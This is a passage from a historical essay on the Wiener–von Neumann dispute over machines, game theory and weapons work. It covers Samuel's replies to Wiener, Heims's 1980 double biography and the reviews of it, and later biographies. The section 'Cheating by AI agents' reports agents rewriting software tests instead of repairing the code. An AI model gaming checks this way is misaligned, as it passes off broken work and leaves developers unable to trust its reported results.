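Wiener's own example was Nelson, who judged from experience that the continental navies were less skilled than the British, so he took risks that would have been foolish against a perfect enemy. Napoleon likewise knew how rigid the Austrian general Wurmser was. Wiener had been harsher in *Cybernetics*, where he called von Neumann's picture of the player as completely intelligent and completely ruthless "an abstraction and a perversion of the facts".

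Wiener also made the practical objection that nobody can work out every line of play in a game as complicated as checkers. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, puts the number of possible choices in a game at 10⁴⁰. But the leading checkers program, as Burck describes it, did look ahead at the opponent's replies and its own counter-replies, which is closer to von Neumann's way of thinking than Wiener allowed.

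Von Neumann could fairly answer that minimax is a form of insurance. A matcher who always shows heads loses 1 every round once the opponent notices and switches to tails. Game theory doesn't require a player to ignore good evidence about an opponent, and the safe strategy is most useful when there is no such evidence. Nuclear war is such a case by Wiener's own account, since he said that nobody could collect a record of it. His criticism is therefore much less helpful about the war machine that worried him most, though it is right about chess.

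A minimax player and a player who exploits an opponent's habits both also need somebody to define what counts as winning. If the scoring is wrong, both will pursue the wrong goal.

### Von Neumann's review of *Cybernetics*

Von Neumann could have answered the warnings in his review of *Cybernetics*, but he wrote mostly about the science. Von Neumann (1949), in *Cybernetics or control and communication in the animal and the machine*, called the book brilliant and "a first, daring attack" on what might become a great subject. He agreed with Wiener that science would turn more and more from energy to information and control. He thought some specialists would find feedback overemphasised, but he excused this because the approach was fresh. He objected to parts of the mathematics of randomness and wanted more credit for older work.

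Von Neumann wrote one sentence about the social warnings in his review. Near the end of a list of topics, he said that the book made "various interesting references" to the social implications of its ideas. He didn't mention slave labour or the unions, and he didn't reply to the attack on his game theory. A short review isn't strong evidence of what he thought, but he also didn't discuss the workers in his 1955 essay on technology, which covered automation.

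### Samuel's replies

The most direct reply came from Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the program that Burck describes. In *Science* of 16 September 1960, Samuel answered that a machine has no will and is not a genie. Pessimists Archive quotes him as writing, "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in." He made an exception for the occasional malfunction. The longer extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives his main argument, that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. Samuel argued that to think otherwise, a person had to believe either in magic or that the human will was an illusion.

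This is a good reply to part of what Wiener wrote. He had compared machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters, and had said that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. That suggests machines with wills of their own, and the comparison was the only reason he gave to expect them.

Wiener's main argument, however, doesn't require a machine to have a will, and the bottle factory has none. Its owner put in an instruction to make as many bottles as possible, and the factory followed it. The danger lies in what Samuel called subsidiary intentions, because a machine can faithfully follow its rules from a badly stated aim to a result that the programmer would hate. Samuel was right that the programmer "put in" that result, if this means that the programmer's instructions caused it. But "put in" can also mean that the programmer foresaw the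 result, and Wiener was worried that the programmer might not foresee it.

In 1964 Samuel came close to conceding Wiener's view that machines would work too fast for people to check them in time. He told Burck that his program beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. He meant this to show that the machine was not superior to man in general.

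Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had by then called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He expected programs to modify their own rules and even design more powerful machines, but he argued that people would have to show them how and would understand more themselves as they did so. This last claim is doubtful, because writing the procedure that adjusted his checkers program's weights did not make Samuel a better player than the program.

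Burck instead argued that companies would be careful, because one that left its judgement to a computer would soon lose business to smarter competitors. This defence works reasonably well for bottle manufacturers, who can learn from another company's bankruptcy, but not for a machine that controls nuclear weapons. Burck did report a warning by two academics, David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, that military systems might react too quickly for the people nominally in charge, and he accepted that they had a point.

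Samuel (1981) returned to the subject seventeen years after Wiener's death. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he commented on a paper Wiener had written in the early 1950s and praised it as level-headed. Wiener had written there that the danger of machines was not an independent will but "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel thought that Wiener later developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with automation, and that his fears had proved "largely unjustified". Wiener had also misjudged what computers would be used for. He doubted that they could do much storing and processing of information, which became their main use, while the automatic factory was still incomplete in 1981.

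Samuel's verdict was fair for its time on jobs, but it came too early to settle much about control. By 1981 few people had put learning machines in charge of anything important, so the lack of disasters showed little about what would happen when they did. Samuel read Wiener's sentence about human stupidities as a sign of complacency. The sentence also contains most of the later warning, since choosing a bad purpose for a machine to carry out is a human shortcoming.

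### Cheating by AI agents

Learning machines now do much work with little supervision, so part of the dispute can now be tested. Developers have caught AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks by themselves, cheating on those tasks. For example, an agent told to make software pass its tests may rewrite the tests instead of repairing the software.

Such cases support Wiener on the point that Samuel disputed. The developers presumably did not want their systems to cheat, but the systems cheated anyway, whether or not they have anything like a will. Even a low rate of cheating would matter at scale, since an agent that cheated on one task in a thousand would cheat about 1,000 times in a million tasks.

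The cheating is relevant to only half of Wiener's argument, though. He feared machines that people could not stop in time, and a case of cheating doesn't by itself show that nobody could have stepped in or that it did much harm.

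## Heims's 1980 biography and the dispute over it

Steve Heims made the contrast between the two men famous in his double biography, *John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener* (MIT Press, 1980). Heims trained as a physicist. According to a biographical note in the 1989 edition of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he earned his doctorate at Stanford and researched statistical mechanics, the physics of systems with too many parts to track individually. He later turned to the social and political setting of scientific work.

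Heims wanted to explain why two mathematicians with so much in common took opposite sides on nuclear weapons. He looked for the answer in each man's upbringing and preferred style of mathematics.

### Mathematical style and politics

Von Neumann liked to reduce a subject to a short list of axioms, basic assumptions from which everything else follows. His 1925 dissertation did this for set theory in a single page of axioms, according to The Nation's *The World John von Neumann Built*. Heims connected this taste with von Neumann's politics. *Their contrasting selves on opposite sides* (Andersen, *Physics Today*, 1981) summarised Heims's argument that von Neumann's search for certainty in mathematics belonged together with his liking for bureaucratic power and his rigid ideology, and that in all of them he refused to give a proper place to chance and change, the material of politics and ethics.

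In a 1988 introduction to Wiener's book, Heims similarly traced Wiener's outlook partly to physics and partly to existentialism. The second law of thermodynamics says that disorder in an isolated system tends to grow, so order can last only in some places and for a time. Wiener thought human life was similar, and that people's main duty was to build "arbitrary enclaves of order and system", with no hope of a final victory. Heims thought this had moved Wiener away from the old ideal of conquering nature and towards working with natural processes.

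Neither link is absurd. Von Neumann's daughter, Marina von Neumann Whitman, wrote in her autobiography of his desire to "impose order and rationality on an inherently disorderly and irrational world". But a wish for order could lead one person to try to win an arms race and another to seek a treaty to end it. Wiener's outlook doesn't determine a person's politics either, since someone defending an enclave of order might well want missiles.

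A bigger problem is that upbringing and mathematical style can't explain by themselves why Wiener changed. He had the same childhood and the same style in 1941, when he was working hard on anti-aircraft guns, as in 1947, when he refused to help with missiles. Upbringing and style might help to explain why Hiroshima turned Wiener against weapons work while von Neumann continued it. But two lives are too few to show that, because any two people differ in hundreds of ways, and each of those differences would match the difference in their politics equally well.

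Comparison with other scientists doesn't support upbringing as the explanation. Leo Szilard and Edward Teller, both physicists, came from Jewish families in Budapest, as von Neumann did. Szilard organised a petition in July 1945 against dropping atomic bombs on Japan without first offering it terms, while Teller campaigned for the hydrogen bomb.

Heims himself conceded in 1988 that cybernetics without Wiener's social philosophy could serve a dehumanising and even militaristic outlook. He wrote that many people who had learned only the techniques were using them for ends Wiener abhorred.

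### The exchange with Rudolf Peierls

Heims's book got good reviews in both the popular and academic press, according to Brown (2006), who reviewed a later biography of Wiener for *Physics Today*. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, was much less impressed. In his February 1982 review, "Odd Couple", he complained of Heims's "inclination to see connections" between von Neumann's abstract ideas about knowledge and practical matters.

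Heims replied that May in The New York Review of Books. He called completely separating thoughts from the thinker "artificial and naive", and said he had written the book partly because so few writers had related a mathematician's style to his motives and circumstances. He said these connections were seldom direct causes, and compared them to the facets of a face in a Cubist painting. He thought Peierls had read a cruder determinism into the book.

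Heims supported his argument by quoting Oppenheimer's remark that judgements of value and style influence "not what has been found, but what has been looked for". But Oppenheimer was talking about how scientists choose their questions, so a reader can agree with him and still doubt that a taste for axioms goes with a taste for military power.

Peierls did agree with Oppenheimer. He answered that such connections are interesting but hard to find, and that Heims had jumped to conclusions, some of them "superficial or plain wrong, and some unintelligible". He said an author who can't prove a conclusion should at least make it plausible.

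Heims and Peierls also argued about why Budapest had produced so many outstanding scientists from middle-class Jewish families. Some people had credited a particular high school. Heims doubted that schools were the main reason, since many schools of the same type existed elsewhere. Peierls replied that the quality of the teachers or the principal matters more than the type of school, so the comparison proved little. Heims protested that Peierls had left out the word "primarily" when paraphrasing him, but the omission doesn't affect Peierls's point.

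Their other example came from economics. Heims had written that von Neumann's theory of economic behaviour rests on "the traditional assumption of scarcity of resources", and quoted the economist Walter Weisskopf on two levels of meaning in the idea of scarcity. Peierls reread the quotation and still couldn't see the distinction, or why the theory, which von Neumann had developed with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, needed one meaning more than the other.

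Heims suspected Peierls of protecting von Neumann's memory. Peierls denied it and said he was "strongly opposed to [von Neumann's] views on many questions", which makes his doubts about Heims's method harder to dismiss. The Cubist comparison protects Heims from the charge of determinism, but it makes his links harder to test. Readers need some way to tell a link that isn't a cause from a coincidence, and Heims didn't offer one in his letter.

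### John McCarthy's unpublished objections

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, was more interested in how Heims treated the politics. McCarthy (1980) drafted a review that October of both Heims's biography and a book by Morris Kline on the foundations of mathematics. His typeset copy dates from December, but no printed version is known.

McCarthy read Heims as arguing that Wiener was moral about the uses of science and von Neumann immoral. He thought Heims often assumed what he had set out to prove. In McCarthy's account, Heims attributed Truman's decision to use the atomic bomb solely to a wish to intimidate the Soviet Union, and called Eisenhower's "atoms for peace" proposals a "benign veneer". McCarthy found no argument for either claim. He also noted that the book's photographs ended with two of deformed Japanese babies. Von Neumann didn't deny that nuclear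 weapons do terrible harm, so such pictures don't refute his reasons for building them.

McCarthy added that Alan Turing's approach to machine thought, proposed in about 1950, had proved more fruitful than Wiener's or von Neumann's. Wiener had started from feedback, and von Neumann had wanted a general logical theory of automata. Turing wanted to study mental processes by programming a computer to carry them out, without building machines that imitated the brain's physiology.

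That verdict was reasonable in 1980 but is now dated. The leading AI systems are now neural networks, which learn by adjusting many internal weights to reduce measured errors. They run as programs on digital computers, much as Turing proposed, but their training is a form of feedback. In any case, a scientist's success with machine thought doesn't show whether he was right about weapons.

### Opposites or friends

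Andersen recommended the book highly, but even he thought Heims had neglected what the two men shared. He thought the contrast between them captured scientists' own doubts about whether their work was legitimate, but wrote that Wiener and von Neumann "don't divide the scientific mind between them". He also found the writing pedestrian and the moral tone cloying.

Freeman Dyson was harsher, writing in The New York Review of Books that Heims had turned the two lives into a struggle between black and white, with von Neumann as the evil genius and Wiener as the good one. In an earlier review, from 1981, Dyson had complained that Heims stood between his characters and the audience instead of letting them speak for themselves. Dyson's main evidence was von Neumann's friendly letter of November 1946 about the brain, which he thought showed how wrong Heims was to portray the men as polar opposites.

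The letter is good evidence of warmth and a shared interest in biology. But von Neumann wrote it before Wiener's public refusal of January 1947, so it can't show that the friendship survived. Von Neumann's generous 1949 review of *Cybernetics* is better evidence of lasting respect, especially since Wiener had attacked his game theory in the book. By Dyson's own account, the two saw little of each other after their paths diverged.

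Heims doesn't seem to have hidden the friendship. A Kirkus Reviews notice of his book, reprinted on the page *‘The Man From the Future’ Recounts the Life of a Restless Genius*, describes two men "whose mutual affection and respect persisted" after politics separated them. Much of Dyson's disagreement with Heims is therefore about emphasis, and Dyson's own emphasis is open to question. He attributed the split to von Neumann's willingness to take government money for research, but von Neumann also pressed for a faster hydrogen bomb programme and for missiles. His friendship with Wiener doesn't rule out their being opposites on those issues.

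The scientific contrast between the two men is also less clear than it looks. Davis (2005), in *The Inner Turbulence of Genius*, recommended Heims to readers who wanted to compare them, and summed up the difference as analog for Wiener and digital for von Neumann. Analog machines represent numbers by continuous quantities such as voltages, while digital machines use separate digits. But Wiener had recommended digital computers to Bush in 1940, and Dyson considered him fluent in both approaches.

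### Later lives of Wiener and von Neumann

Pesi Masani, an Indian-born mathematician who had written papers with Wiener in the 1950s, published a biography of him in 1990. Dyson thought it the best of three biographies of Wiener from a scholarly point of view, and the only one to portray him as a working mathematician. Masani wrote of the "parallel evolutions" of von Neumann and Wiener, and discussed von Neumann's position separately in a chapter on Wiener's views about global policy and military science.

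Masani was close to Wiener but still criticized him. He discussed Wiener's resignation from the National Academy of Sciences under the heading "muddled ideas on science academies". Heims took a more favorable view of the resignation, explaining in 1988 that Wiener feared membership of so exclusive a body would compromise his independence.

Wiener's daughters helped the journalists Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman with *Dark Hero of the Information Age* (2004) and gave them access to his private papers. Conway and Siegelman proposed a much more specific link between private life and science than the ones Peierls had criticised. In 1951 Wiener suddenly broke with the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and McCulloch's young colleagues, with whom he had planned to study nerves and brains. Conway and Siegelman blamed Wiener's wife, Margaret. They wrote that she had falsely told him that members of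 the group had seduced one of his daughters.

Brown found this argument compelling. Dyson also found the evidence convincing, but pointed out that the story of Margaret's accusation came from one informant, Rosenblueth, who told it ten years after the event. Even a link with a date, a witness and an immediate result can be hard for a biographer to establish, and a link between set theory and nuclear strategy will be far harder.

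Ananyo Bhattacharya's *The Man from the Future* (2021), a biography of von Neumann, was written with the encouragement of von Neumann's daughter, according to Physics World. Parts of it conflict with the image of him as an untroubled weapons maker. As The Nation's reviewer retells it, von Neumann came home from Los Alamos in the spring of 1945 and told his wife, Klári, that he and his colleagues were creating a monster that would change history, "provided there is any history left". He grew even more agitated when he talked about the future of computers, and she gave him sleeping pills and a strong drink. Spinney's *John von Neumann, not the coldest of cold warriors* (2021) adds that he expected scientists to become both "the most hated" and "the most wanted" citizens of any country.

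The same reviewer quotes von Neumann as saying that it would be unethical for scientists not to do what they know is feasible, however terrible the consequences. If he said this, he thought he had an ethical duty to go on, so he was not indifferent to ethics. The rule is bad as stated, because it would oblige scientists to build anything they could, including weapons that would help only the side they thought should lose.

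The reviewer found Bhattacharya too celebratory and made an argument that resembles Heims's. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that anyone who prefers a to b, and b to c, also prefers a to c. The reviewer objected that real people often can't rank their desires consistently, and that by hiding this difference between logic and real life, von Neumann had worsened the dangers he feared. This criticism is easier to test than Heims's because it doesn't depend on von Neumann's character. Psychologists can check whether people's choices are consistent, and historians whether game theory misled the officials who used it.

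### Disputed facts and disputed judgements

More evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Heims wrote in 1988 that Wiener's refusal had offended or embarrassed most of his scientific colleagues, who saw him as "an eccentric at best". Davis, who was a student in Cambridge, Massachusetts, after the war, remembered that most mathematicians respected the choice and then did what they wanted. Both could be right, since people can respect a colleague's conscience and still find him odd, but letters from 1947 would be better evidence than either account.

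The sources for the two lives also have different weaknesses. Wiener wrote two volumes of autobiography, and a writer in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) warned that some accounts of him may "overly mirror" the image he created in them of himself as a Cold War hero of mathematics. McCarthy, who had little sympathy with Wiener's politics, thought the volumes were usually very objective. Von Neumann left no memoir, so his biographers rely more on family memories and anecdotes. An article on the history site Bunk points out that he enjoyed provoking people, which makes it hard to know whether he meant his remark about bombing the Soviet Union.

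The moral disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Whether von Neumann was wrong to work on the hydrogen bomb depends on how much danger the Soviet Union posed, how much danger the weapon added, and how far scientists are responsible for what governments do with their work. His motives matter for judging him as a person, but they don't determine whether he was right about policy, and the same is true of Wiener. Kline reports in *Wiener, Norbert* that from the 1980s some scholars in the humanities praised Wiener's opposition to militarism, while others blamed cybernetics for a way of thinking that turns people into part-machines.

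Heims still had a good reason to study motives. He thought it especially important to understand what drives people who speed up an arms race, and that knowledge could help others anticipate them or change their minds. But knowing people's motives doesn't refute their arguments. Peierls treated motives and arguments separately, rejecting many of von Neumann's views and also much of Heims's explanation of them.
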